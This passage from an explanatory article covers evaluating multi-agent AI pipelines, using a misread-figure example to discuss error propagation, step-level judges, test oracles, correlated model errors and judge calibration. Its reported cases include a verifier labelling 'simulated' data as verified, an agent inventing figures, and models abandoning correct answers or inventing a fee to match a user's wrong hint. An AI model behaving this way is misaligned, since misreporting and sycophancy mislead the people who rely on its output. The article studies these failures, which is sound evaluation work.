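| GPT-5.1, GPT-oss-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 together | 0.49 | 0.82 |

Each single model analysed each run three times, while each model in the combination analysed each run once. The combination did better with the same number of analyses, probably because different models detect different mistakes.

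MP-Bench has different labels, a different measure and mostly newer models than the original Who&When tests, and any of these could have raised the scores. The experiment therefore can't establish In et al.'s conclusion that earlier studies found poor results because of how they scored the models, not because the models lacked the ability. Scoring the same predictions with both measures would isolate the effect of the measure. The results do support using a model to shortlist suspicious steps, which the firm can then test by replay.

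### How far an error travels before it shows

Once the firm knows where an error began, it can measure how long the error went unstopped. The symptom is the step at which the system delivers the wrong output or the run ends without an answer. Then:

origin-to-symptom distance = symptom step − origin step

relative distance = origin-to-symptom distance / number of steps in the run

In the run with the misread 98, the reader acts at step 1 and the reviewer approves at step 4, so the distance is 3 and the relative distance is 0.75. Distance is a chain-level metric because it depends on what the later agents did with the error. A longer distance means the firm paid for more work based on a mistake and has more of the trace to search.

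Wang and colleagues measured the distance from origin to failure in their collection of failed runs. They defined the origin as the earliest fault whose consequences seem to reach the failure, because they did not replay the runs. In the 88 runs from Who&When, the median origin was 18% of the way through the run, and the median distance was 5.5 steps, or 67% of the run. The mean distance was much higher, at 17.9 steps, because of a few very long cases, the longest of which was 126 steps. The median distance was 18 steps for the hand-crafted system and 5 for the generated ones.

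They also counted hops, the recorded points at which an agent reused the wrong information. Across all 95 runs, the median number of hops between origin and symptom was 5, and the range was 2 to 8. The number of hops can differ greatly from the number of steps. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some files were. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The origin and symptom were more than 80 steps apart, but the error hardly moved, because the same agent kept relying on the same false belief.

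In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trace contained evidence against the error before the symptom appeared, so the agents had a chance to notice the problem. In 60 of those 68 (88%), no agent acted on the evidence. In 41 of the 60, an agent had the evidence in its input but never mentioned it, and in the other 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. In one case, a verifier noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

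Detection alone didn't solve the problem either. In the 29 runs with a flagged deviation, the erring agent or its orchestrator flagged it in 17, a tool or verifier in 9 and another agent in 3. Agents responded to problems in 34 runs, usually with a retry or a new plan, but only four of these responses removed even part of the error. A typical new plan changed the next action but kept the assumption that had caused the error. Restarting from an earlier point often wouldn't have helped, because in 56 runs the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule and would have recurred.

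A language model located these origins, and Wang and colleagues report no check of its agreement with people other than a comparison with the human labels in Who&When. The model's origin matched the human label exactly in 40 of the 88 runs. It was later in 11 and earlier in 37, often because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption.

The firm should also record the distance from the origin to the first warning. If the analyst flags the 98 as suspicious and the reviewer approves the draft anyway, the first warning comes after one step and the symptom after three. In that case, the firm has to change what happens after a warning. If no warning comes, it needs a better check.

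Because the distance counts spans, it is less reliable for comparing systems that record their steps differently. It can also rise when a system improves. If a new check catches most errors within one step, the remaining failures will be the ones that were hard to detect, and their median distance may be longer than before. The firm should therefore report the number of failed runs alongside the distance.

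### Scoring every step

Another approach is to judge each step separately. Madvil and colleagues, who work for the evaluation company Deepchecks, start with the smallest spans in a trace, which are single calls to a model or a tool. A judge model scores each model call from 1 to 5 on whether it followed its instructions and whether its reasoning was sound. It scores each tool call on whether it did what it was meant to do. Other checks look for error messages and refusals to answer. A span passes if it reaches the threshold on every measure.

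By default, a parent span then fails if any of its children fails. The firm can follow the failures down from the top of the tree of spans to the calls that caused them, and read the judge's explanation for each. In the run with the misread 98, a judge with access to the filing should fail the reader's call and pass the analyst's. REPA's fault finder also tries to separate an agent's own faults from inherited ones.

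By default, a single failed step fails the whole run, which is a strict rule, especially for long runs. Suppose every step is sound, but the judge wrongly fails 2% of steps, independently of one another. The chance that a run fails is then 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%, for four steps and 1 − 0.98³³, or about 49%, for 33 steps. Madvil and colleagues acknowledge that one formatting slip can also fail a whole run, even if it didn't affect the reasoning. Their software allows other rules, such as failing a parent only when more than a given share of its children fail.

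Some problems are visible only across several steps, so the judge also scores each agent's work as a whole. It checks whether the agent followed its plan, whether its tool calls covered the task, whether it used tools wastefully and whether the final answer was complete. In one example, a system had to find two airflow figures in a YouTube video and eventually made them up. Human annotators had identified four problems. The scores for single calls revealed the invented figures and a badly formatted tool call. The scores for whole agents revealed the invented figures too, along with a failed search and repeated use of a tool that wasn't working.

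Madvil and colleagues tested the method on TRAIL, a set of 148 traces in which people had marked 841 errors. Some traces come from a multi-agent research system answering questions from the GAIA benchmark, and the others from a single agent repairing software in SWE-bench. For comparison, they also had GPT-5.4, their judge model, read each trace in one go.

| Measure | Step by step, GAIA | Whole trace, GAIA | Step by step, SWE-bench | Whole trace, SWE-bench |
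|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localization accuracy | 0.823 | 0.292 | 0.860 | 0.070 |
| Right location and right type of error | 0.616 | 0.146 | 0.638 | 0.014 |
| Score for types of error (F1) | 0.547 | 0.434 | 0.698 | 0.504 |

The difference is smallest for identifying types of error. When GPT-5.4 read the whole trace, it often identified the type of error but placed it in the wrong span. Some traces were too long for it to read, including 22.6% of those from SWE-bench. Madvil and colleagues conclude that the evaluation method limits performance more than the model's ability does. The comparison supports this, but their method also used more judge calls and more detailed criteria, so splitting the trace may not explain all of the improvement.

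Localization accuracy here is the share of flagged spans that annotators had also marked. It doesn't measure how many of the 841 errors the method found. A judge that flagged one obvious error per trace could score 100% and still miss most of the errors, since the traces contain an average of almost six. The annotators' marks are also inconsistent. In one trace, an agent made the same badly formatted call four times, and the annotators marked the tool's span for the first two calls and the model's span for the other two.

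TRAIL measures how well a method locates errors, so a high score on it doesn't mean that the method can pick out the error that made the run fail. The firm could use the step scores to choose which steps to replay first. If every step passes and the sentence is still misleading, as with the nine-month footnote, the firm should check the instructions and what information each agent had access to.

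## Judging a chain when there is no reference answer

Most of the measures so far need a known correct answer. The firm can plant errors in old filings and replay old failures because it has checked those figures by hand, but it has no checked figures for a filing that came out this morning.

### The test oracle problem

Software testers call the difficulty of judging output without a reference answer the oracle problem. *Retromorphic Testing* (2023) describes a test oracle as a mechanism for deciding whether a system's output is correct for a given input. A tester can write one in a few lines for a program that sorts a list. But *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) lists compilers, simulators and search engines among the programs that may have no usable oracle. The correct output of such programs is hard to work out.

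*Production Monitoring to Improve Test Suites* (2020) cites a survey that sorts automated oracles into specified, derived and implicit ones. A specified oracle comes from a written description of correct behaviour, such as the contracts between the firm's agents. A derived oracle comes from other evidence, such as the recorded behaviour of an earlier version. An implicit oracle needs no knowledge of the task because it checks for failures, such as crashes, that are wrong for almost any program. The firm's error rate relies on an implicit oracle, so it can't detect the 98.

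*A Methodological Analysis of Empirical Studies in Quantum Software Testing* (2026) treats ground truth as an ideal oracle that is always right, and notes that practical oracles can rarely avoid both passing faulty outputs and failing correct ones. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls it unreasonable to assume a single true oracle exists, since one engineer's idea of correct behaviour may differ from another's. For a chain of agents, the choice of oracle depends partly on which of the five meanings of correctness the firm has in mind.

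Testers who lack a full oracle use partial ones, which can judge some outputs but not all. *Testing Medical Rules Web Services in Practice* (2024) suggests four for a service that applies medical rules to data. Testers could compare its results with an earlier version, compare them with a reference implementation, change the rules in ways that have a predictable effect, or ask a language model whether each result is right. The firm has similar options, but each sometimes needs information beyond the trace.

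### Why a trace can't always reveal the truth

Suppose company A's filing lists costs of 80 last year and 98 this year, and the reader copies both correctly. Company B's filing lists 80 and 88, but the reader misreads the 88 as 98. In both runs, the analyst receives 80 and 98, the writer reports that costs rose by more than 20%, and the reviewer approves. The messages are identical apart from the companies' names, but the writer's claim is true for A and false for B.

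Let T be the trace and f any method of scoring it. Then:

if T(A) = T(B), then f(T(A)) = f(T(B))

Any score computed from the trace alone must therefore be the same for both runs. A deterministic judge that sees only the trace will either wrongly approve B or wrongly reject A. A judge with some randomness may give different answers on different occasions, but it is equally likely to approve either run.

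Scores based on traces can still separate runs whose traces differ, such as one where the analyst's arithmetic is wrong. They can also estimate how often a certain kind of trace ends in a true sentence. If 970 of 1,000 runs with equivalent traces were right, approving all of them would be sensible, but 30 false sentences would get through. A more capable judge with the same information couldn't pick out those 30. Ao and colleagues' result about networks of agents rests on the same principle, that more processing can't replace missing information.

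The argument depends on what the trace contains. If the firm stores a copy of the filing with each run, one trace contains a 98 and the other an 88, so a judge that reads the filing can tell them apart. But even a perfect copy of the filing wouldn't reveal whether company B misstated its own costs. A judge may also use information about the company from its training or a web search, but then its score no longer depends on the trace alone.

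Four kinds of outside information can separate the two runs:

- Sources. Someone looks up the figure on the page of the filing.
- Fresh measurements. The firm gets new evidence about the same figure, such as a sharper scan or a machine-readable version of the accounts.
- Later outcomes. Next year's filing will normally print this year's costs again for comparison. The firm could use it to check a whole year of the reader's work, although some companies will have restated their figures.
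- Expert audits. An employee reads the filing and writes her own sentence before she sees the agents' version. She might notice the nine-month footnote, which a check of the figures alone would miss.

Checking the chain's output against sources or fresh measurements can stop a false sentence from reaching the client. Later outcomes arrive too late for that, but they take little effort to collect and cover every figure, so they are a good way to estimate how often the chain is wrong.

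### Eight tests on the misread 98

| Test | What the firm does | Does it catch the 98? |
|---|---|---|
| Source checking | Compares the 98 with the filing | Yes, if the check reads the right row correctly |
| Recomputation | Repeats (98 − 80) / 80 | No |
| Internal consistency | Compares the agents' messages with one another | No |
| Rules that must always hold | Checks, for example, that the separate costs add up to the total | Only if the reader also extracted the separate costs |
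| Metamorphic test | Changes the currency unit and checks that the growth rate stays the same | No |
| Repeated runs | Runs the reader several times on the same filing | Only if the reader sometimes gets it right |
| Other models | Gives the filing to a different model | Only if that model doesn't make the same mistake |
| Replay with altered inputs | Puts a known figure in the same place on the page | Not directly, but it can show that the 98 is unreliable |

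The false result passes recomputation and consistency checks because 22.5% is the correct rise from 80 to 98, and every later message agrees with it. These checks are still worth running because a source check covers only the figures taken from the filing, while recomputation covers what the agents calculated from them. If both 80 and 88 match the filing and a program confirms the 10% rise, the firm has good evidence for the whole sentence.

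Rules can catch more errors when they use more of the source. The 98 passes the rule "Costs must be positive." Suppose the filing divides this year's costs into wages of 50, materials of 24 and energy of 14. If the reader also extracts these figures, which add up to 88, a program can flag the conflict with the total of 98. The conflict doesn't show which figure is wrong, so someone has to look at the page.

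#### Changing the unit

A metamorphic test changes the input and checks that the output changes in the way it should, or stays the same if it should. It doesn't need the correct output for either version. For a growth rate g, calculated from last year's costs c₀ and this year's costs c₁, multiplying both by the same number k should make no difference:

g(k × c₀, k × c₁) = g(c₀, c₁)

If the firm converts the reader's figures from millions to thousands, the analyst receives 80,000 and 98,000 and again calculates 22.5%. The false result passes because the common factor cancels out, as it did when the reader misread both figures.

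The test can also find other mistakes. Suppose the analyst tries to exclude a one-off charge of 3 million but subtracts 3 whatever the unit. In millions, it calculates (98 − 3 − 80) / 80, or 18.75%. In thousands, it calculates (98,000 − 3 − 80,000) / 80,000, or about 22.5%. The two answers conflict, so the firm knows something is wrong even if it doesn't know the correct growth rate.

Where the firm makes the change also matters. If it converts the amounts in the filing from dollars to euros at 0.9, the 80 and 88 become 72 and 79.2. A reader that confuses 88 with 98 now has different digits to read, and if it reads them correctly, the growth rate is 10%, which conflicts with the earlier 22.5%. A metamorphic test can therefore detect a misreading if the reader processes the changed input and the change alters what it has to recognise. Changing the filing is practical when its text is machine-readable.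 For a scan, a program would first have to read the figures itself, and could make the same mistake.

Choosing a valid relation takes some knowledge of the subject. For example, converting both years' figures at one exchange rate preserves the growth rate, but converting each year's figure at its own average rate usually doesn't. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) gives the need for such knowledge as one reason oracles remain hard to find, along with the difficulty of stating the desired properties formally.

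#### Running the reader again

Repeated runs help with mistakes that vary from run to run, provided the reader's usual answer is right, because a majority vote makes the usual answer more likely to win. Suppose a blurred digit makes the reader misread 88 as 98 in 30% of runs, independently each time. A majority vote over five runs is then wrong only 16% of the time. If the reader makes this mistake in 90% of runs, the vote is wrong 99% of the time, and the firm would do slightly better with a single run.

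The firm should therefore record how much the answers vary as well as which one wins. Even if the reader misreads the digit 90% of the time, there is about a 41% chance that at least one of five runs gives 88, which could prompt someone to check the page. If the reader misreads the digit every time, the answers won't disagree.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separated these two kinds of error in small models that made rough numerical estimates. Once the researchers removed the average error for each question and run, the remaining errors of different draws from a model were almost uncorrelated (correlations between −0.010 and 0.032). Averaging many draws removes that random part but leaves the error that all draws on a question share.

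#### Changing what is on the page

Earlier, replaying the chain with a corrected message helped locate the origin of a known failure. Without a reference answer, the firm can still replace the 98 with 88 and see the sentence change, but this only shows that the sentence depends on the figure.

The firm can learn more by changing the page. It could put a known 88 in the same row, with the same font and blur, and run the reader again. If the reader outputs 98, its original 98 could also have come from an 88. The firm still wouldn't know what the original page contains, but it would know to check the figure before accepting it. If the reader outputs 88, the firm can be somewhat more confident in the original 98, since the reader can at least tell the two numbers apart under those conditions.

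### RAudit

RAudit, which Chang and Geng presented in January 2026, is a more general way to assess reasoning without a reference answer. A judge model, which isn't given the correct answer, reads an agent's reasoning and checks whether the steps support the conclusion. It scores the reasoning from 0 to 1 on each of the four criteria described earlier (logic, evidence, alternatives and causal reasoning), and a weighted average gives an overall score. If the overall score is below a target (0.8 in the experiments), the judge criticises the reasoning and the agent tries again, for up to five rounds.

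Suppose the judge scores the run with the misread 98 and weights the criteria equally. If it sees only the agents' messages, it might give 1 for logic, 1 for evidence, 0.5 for alternatives and 1 for causal reasoning. The average is 0.875, so the run passes. If the judge also has the filing, it might lower the evidence score to 0.2, which would reduce the average to 0.675 and fail the run. But if the agents had discussed alternatives thoroughly enough to score 1, the average would be 0.8 and the run would pass despite the wrong figure. The firm should therefore set a separate minimum for evidence.

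#### The experiment with wrong hints

Chang and Geng gave each model 500 grade-school maths problems, first without a hint and then with a confident but wrong hint from the user. The judge criticised the reasoning in the second set of answers, and the models revised those answers. The table shows accuracy for four of the six models when the judge took a stern tone.

| Model | Without a hint | With a wrong hint | After the audit |
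|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92.4% | 83.6% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.2% | 90.2% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 97.2% | 91.6% | 94.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.4% | 95.4% | 98.0% |

In one case, Llama added 20 and 25 and got 45, but then answered 50 to agree with the user. The judge pointed out the contradiction, and Llama changed its answer to 45. A judge can catch this sort of error without a reference answer because the reasoning and the conclusion don't match.

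The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from checking the reasoning. The comparison was with a single attempt, so some of the gain may come from the second attempt itself. Llama also received an instruction from the judge not to prioritize outside hints, which could have helped even without a check of its reasoning.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. The accuracy figures for all six models imply that the stern audit produced a net gain of about 124 right answers. But an appendix that counts changed answers lists 46 that went from wrong to right and 32 that went from right to wrong, a net gain of only 14, so the two totals can't describe the same set of runs.

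According to the appendix, polite audits turned 88 right answers into wrong ones, compared with 32 for stern audits. In one case, Claude correctly calculated that a house would cost $9,500 more than the buyer's budget. The judge praised the work but asked whether the hint of $11,403 might mean that Claude had missed a setup fee. Claude then invented a fee to match the hint. Chang and Geng attribute such cases to tone, but this judge also suggested that the wrong answer might be right.

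#### Causal questions

The second experiment used 1,000 short cases that asked whether a causal claim was justified. Each contained a trap, such as a confounder (a third factor that affects both the supposed cause and the supposed effect). Accuracy before the audit was only 33–52%. In the most demanding version, the judge named the trap and made the model list the variables and the links between them. Accuracy rose by 9.7 percentage points for Llama and 8.0 for Claude. For the other three models, the change was between −2.2 and 0.9 points, within the margin of error.

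The judge detected 77–91% of the models' errors, but about half of the detected errors remained after revision. The models also abandoned between a fifth and a third of their correct answers. If the firm used such a judge, it would do better to send suspicious runs to a person than to let the agents revise them.

The choice of judge affected the conclusions. Criticism seemed to help four of the five models when GPT-4o judged the responses, but only one when GPT-5.2 judged the same responses. For Claude, the net number of improved answers fell from +30 to −11. Evaluators still need reference answers to check how far they can trust a judge, even if they can calculate the score without them.

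#### Reasonableness and truth

RAudit measures whether reasoning is reasonable, not whether its conclusion is true. In a maths problem, sound steps lead to the right answer because the question contains every fact the solver needs. The firm's later agents don't have the filing, so they can reason soundly and still reach a false conclusion.

Chang and Geng found a similar limit in their own results. In 51 of the causal cases, no audit corrected any of the five models. In many of these, the models' reasoning was structured like a careful argument but reached the same biased conclusion. They acknowledge that an audit can detect a conflict between steps and conclusion but can't correct reasoning that is consistently wrong.

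The maths and causal experiments also used RAudit's single-agent mode, so the accuracy figures don't show how well it works on a chain. A two-agent version compares the agents' positions and the evidence they cite. If both reason well but still disagree, it can return no answer and list the missing evidence. That would be useful to the firm, which could check the filing to settle a question like "which row contains this year's total costs?"

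### What agreement between models is worth

One check is to give the same filing to another model and compare the answers, much as testers compare two programs that should produce the same output. As with the worker and checker earlier, this check is more useful the less often the two make the same mistakes.

Measured rates of shared error are often high. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) examined two large sets of multiple-choice results. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the corresponding figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture chose the same wrong answer more often, but so did more accurate models, even after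 the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

Using one model's answers to mark another's can mislead a firm about the second model's accuracy. When Kim, Garg and colleagues did this, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It also underrated more accurate models because it couldn't give them credit for correct answers to questions it got wrong.

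Multiple-choice questions may exaggerate how often models agree on a wrong answer, because a single tempting option can attract every model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting could not identify which one. A misread figure could take many values, so two readers are less likely to match by chance, but both could still misread a blurred 88 as 98.

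#### Errors on open questions

Models' errors also coincide on other kinds of task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is inevitable in forecasting because everyone tends to get surprising events wrong, but that applies to people too.

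*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found a correlation of 0.591 between draws from different models. The effective number of independent draws among N draws with correlation ρ is:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

For 30 draws, this gives 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.591), or 1.65. If the firm averaged estimates from 30 such models, it would reduce the error less than if it averaged two independent estimates.

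Shared evidence is one likely cause. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), three agents from different companies decided how betting markets on real events should pay out. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, and when the DeepSeek agent was wrong, the Llama agent was also wrong 77% of the time. The researchers usually found that the retrieved evidence was ambiguous, incomplete or misleading. A faulty text version of the filing would affect the firm's readers in the same way.

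#### Choosing a second model

A model from another company isn't necessarily an independent check. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models that judged which of two answers was better. On one benchmark, errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different companies, about the same as among Google's Gemini models (0.40), but at only 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight one. A weaker model could thus be a better check than another leading model, although it would probably raise more false objections.

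Some leading models seem to differ. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.90 between eight models' deviations over 62 tasks, but only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's. Because the result for a pair varies so much between tasks, the firm would have to measure it on its own filings.

An evaluation should also count how often all the models are wrong at once, and not rely on correlations between pairs. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all 15 models in a group failed together on 16 of 480 questions in one set and 6 of 200 in another, or about 3% of each. That was far more than a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations, and the gap remained with only one model from each company. The exact rate is uncertain because there were so few shared failures, but a vote can't help in these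 cases, since every model either says that nothing is wrong or gives some other wrong answer.

Agreement may not be a good guide to which answers are right. A study in the journal *Scientific Reports* asked ten models to label 108 medical claims as true, false or disputed. According to Naked Science's *Ученые из России обнаружили систематические ошибки ИИ при проверке медицинской информации*, a Russian news report, the three strongest models agreed on 90 claims and were wrong on 31% of those. A vote of three models was right on 67.6% of claims. If both figures cover the same answers, the models were right on about 69% of claims when they agreed and 61% when they didn't. Part of the reason for the errors was that models called nearly 60% of claims disputed, when only 26% were, and several models can easily agree on a cautious answer without good evidence for it.

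### When agents see one another's answers

The models in those studies mostly answered separately. Agents in a chain can also influence one another, so their agreement may reflect that influence more than the evidence.

Bertalanič and Fortuna, in *The Cost of Consensus*, compared debates among copies of one model with a single copy that checked its own work. They found that debate amplified errors as agents gave in to one another and often did worse than the single copy on hard benchmarks. The result concerns unguided debate among identical models, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from debate among agents with different evidence.

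Giving agents different evidence isn't always enough, though. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) tested groups whose members each held part of the relevant information. According to a Chinese summary of the study, *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), most groups struggled to combine what their members knew. The best groups chose the right option about 85% of the time, less often than a single agent with all the information. Making the agents more sceptical led them to dismiss correct objections, and keeping them open made them easier to manipulate. For the firm, this is another reason to try one agent with the whole filing first.

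Other experiments studied conformity on questions with no correct answer. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had large populations of agents recommend unfamiliar songs. When agents could see how many recommendations each song already had, early leads grew into extreme results that depended less and less on the songs' appeal. The agents were generally far more susceptible to this than people, and less able to correct it. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, ran simulations with nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. Agents' choices reflected both their own bias and a tendency to follow the majority, which could keep a group in a position that conflicted with the values its members showed individually. Neither experiment gives a factual error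 rate, but both show that a large majority can form without new evidence.

Counting the agents that received a message doesn't show how many used it. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents take in only part of what they see, so models based on who is connected to whom overstate how much information a group combines. The paper proposes measuring how much each agent actually influences the others.

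The firm can make agreement more informative by collecting each reader's figures before any reader sees another's answer. It should keep these first answers in the trace. If one reader starts with 88 and the other with 98, and both settle on 98 after discussion, the firm should treat the run as a disagreement and have someone check the page.

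## Checking the scores and reporting them beside the usual metrics

Most chain-level metrics need a model or a person to judge whether an error or a claim is still present. If the judge tends to make the same kind of mistake, the metric will be wrong too, and running more tests won't correct it.

### A judge that counted reports as errors

The first version of *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, from June 2026, concluded that agents contaminate one another's work when each sees everything the others write. The measured hallucination rate rose from 0.492 when the agents exchanged no messages to 0.658 when they shared everything. A later version withdrew the conclusion because the judge may have counted an agent's report of a teammate's mistake as the agent's own mistake. Nobody can check this for the original runs, since the judge's summaries were saved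 but the agents' outputs were not, so the later version re-scored newer runs whose outputs were available.

In these runs, a planner, a booking agent and an advisor prepared a trip for two people. The booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination, the advisor's gave the weather for the wrong month, and the planner's notes covered only part of the trip. The original judge, GPT-4o-mini, received one output and six true facts, such as the destination and the budget, and listed every fact that the output contradicted. Any incompatible statement counted, so if the planner wrote that the booking agent had the wrong city, the judge marked the planner's destination as wrong.

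For the re-score, three judges from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba labelled each fact, and the majority label counted. The four possible labels were asserted wrong, attributed to another source, asserted correct and absent. The table shows the share of facts with each label when the agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Score | No messages | Full sharing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge: contradicted | 28.9% | 55.4% | +26.5 points |
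| New judges: asserted wrong or attributed | 27.3% | 47.3% | +20.0 points |
| New judges: attributed only | 14.8% | 36.9% | +22.0 points |
| New judges: asserted wrong only | 12.5% | 10.4% | −2.1 points |

The 95% interval for the last difference runs from −4.6 to +0.4 points, so it gives no sign that sharing made agents assert more wrong values. With full sharing, the planner and the advisor produced 50 of the scored outputs. The new judges found that 49 of these attributed the wrong destination to another source and one gave the correct destination.

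This mistake is worse than random noise because it affects one side of the comparison more than the other. Agents that see a teammate's error have more chances to mention it, whether or not they believe it. A firm that used the original score to choose between two designs would favour the one whose agents didn't mention their disagreements.

The re-score covers only 10 runs with full sharing and 25 without messages, and no person has yet checked the labels. The three judges agreed well (a kappa of 0.76), but they could all be wrong in the same way. The study also compared runs with and without planted errors to test whether the new score could detect errors. The share of asserted errors was 12 points higher in the runs with planted errors, but 97% of that difference came from the booking agent, which had instructions to state the wrong values. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the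 judges would notice a teammate adopting an error.

Later runs gave mixed results. With 40 runs per condition and two Claude models as judges, sharing lowered the asserted rate by 5.1 points when both judges had to agree on an error, but raised it by 1.6 points when one judge was enough. In a smaller trial with Claude Opus 5.5 agents, the rate fell from 15.6% to 1.8%. In the original runs with Llama agents, 2 of 40 teammate outputs asserted the wrong destination. The new labels explain most of the original 26.5-point rise, but they don't show that sharing never spreads errors.

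In the later runs, one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, often reached its length limit before it finished its labels, and the study's rules treated a missing label as no error. With one version of the judge's instructions, 442 of 648 replies had at least one unreadable label. Under that version, wrong values seemed to appear less often with sharing, whereas they appeared more often under most other versions. The firm should report missing labels separately instead of counting them as passes.

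### When the reference judges are also models

REPA, which predicts how a change spreads through a workflow, also depends on a judge. To choose one, *From Local Errors to System Failures* compared several cheaper models with GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. For 200 questions, each model scored how much worse an agent's output became after the researchers planted an error. The reference was the average of the scores that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 gave under two sets of instructions.

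The comparison used Lin's concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 only when two sets of scores are identical:

concordance = 2 × covariance / (variance of x + variance of y + (mean of x − mean of y)²)

If the reference scores are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and the judge gives 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the ordinary correlation is 1, because the scores rise together. The concordance is only 0.57, because the judge is always 0.2 too high.

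The reported concordance with the reference was 0.87 for factual errors and 0.60 for hallucinations. The hallucination figure is low partly because hallucinations are harder to score consistently. Concordance between the two reference models was 0.93 for factual errors but only 0.75 for hallucinations.

These figures measure the judge's agreement with two other models, not its accuracy, and those models may share its mistakes. The researchers also point out that REPA's published predictions were based on older scores from a different scoring procedure, and the audit doesn't validate those scores. To check its own judge, the firm needs at least some labels from people who have read the filings.

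### Correcting for a judge's error rates

With those labels, the firm can estimate two rates. Sensitivity is the share of bad runs that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of good runs that it clears. Suppose they are 70% and 90%. If p is the true share of bad runs, then:

flagged share = 0.7 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p)

Rearranging gives the correction:

p = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

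If the judge flags 18% of runs, the estimated true rate is (0.18 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.08 / 0.60, or 13.3%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

In 1,000 runs, about 133 would be bad. The judge would flag 93 of them and miss 40. It would also flag 87 good runs, so almost half of its 180 flags would be false alarms. The correction improves the estimate of the overall rate but can't identify which flags are false.

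The estimated share of bad runs also depends heavily on the specificity. With the same flags, the estimate would be 20% if the specificity were 95% instead of 90%, and 5.5% if it were 85%. A person has to check about 140 good runs to measure a specificity of about 90% to within 5 points.

Both rates have to come from runs like the ones the firm wants to score. A judge may catch 70% of planted errors but fewer real ones. Its rates may also change with the design of the chain. In the travel study, the original judge raised more false alarms when agents shared their work, so a correction based on runs without messages would have left much of the false increase in place.

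The firm can avoid relying on old error rates by checking a sample of both flagged and unflagged runs. Suppose the judge flags 360 of 2,000 runs. An employee checks 100 of those at random and finds 52 bad, then checks 200 of the others and finds 10 bad. The estimated overall rate is:

0.18 × 52% + 0.82 × 5% = 13.5%

If she checked only the flagged runs, she would never find out how many bad ones the judge missed.

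### False alarms from many checks

False alarms add up over handoff checks just as they do over step scores. If a run goes through 20 independent checks and each passes good work 98% of the time, 33% of clean runs (1 − 0.98²⁰) will get at least one flag. If only 3% of runs are bad, fewer than one in ten flagged runs will be bad, even if the checks catch every bad run.

To keep false flags to 5% of clean runs, each check would have to pass good work about 99.7% of the time. This assumes the checks make errors independently, which is doubtful when the same program runs at every handoff. If each of the 20 checks had a 2% false alarm rate, the share of clean runs flagged could range from 2%, if all the false alarms fell on the same runs, to 40%, if no two did. The firm can measure the actual share by sending known good runs through all the checks and counting how many are flagged.

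### How many runs are enough

Even a perfect judge leaves uncertainty when the firm tests only a sample of runs. Suppose 100 independent runs produce no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰

If a system's true failure rate is 2.95%, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 independent runs is 5%, so 100 runs without a failure put the upper 95% bound on the failure rate at about 3%. As a rule of thumb, when no run fails, the bound is 3 divided by the number of runs. Claiming a rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 runs without a failure, and claiming a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

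When failures do occur, the Wilson method gives a reasonable interval. If 60 of 200 planted errors survive, the survival rate is 30%, with a 95% interval of about 24–37%. Suppose a new version of the chain lets 48 of another 200 survive, or 24%. The rate fell by 6 points, but the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 3, so the new version may be no better. Planting the same errors in both versions would usually make the comparison more precise, because it removes differences in how hard the errors are to catch.

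These calculations require independent runs. Repeated runs on one filing tend to succeed or fail together, and so do several errors in one report. In the travel study, scores for runs with the same scenario had a correlation of 0.39. If the firm ran 20 filings five times each and found a similar correlation, its 100 runs would contain about as much information as:

100 / (1 + 4 × 0.39) = 39 independent runs

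With no failures, the upper bound would then be about 7% instead of 3%. Testing more filings is usually better than repeating the same ones.

### A worked scorecard

The firm can now report chain-level metrics beside the standard ones. Suppose it has given the reviewer the filing and added a script that compares the reader's figures with the filing and holds the run for an employee if any differ. The chain processes 2,000 filings in a 30-day month, with four calls for each filing. All the results below are invented.

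| Metric | Result | Denominator | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | | | |
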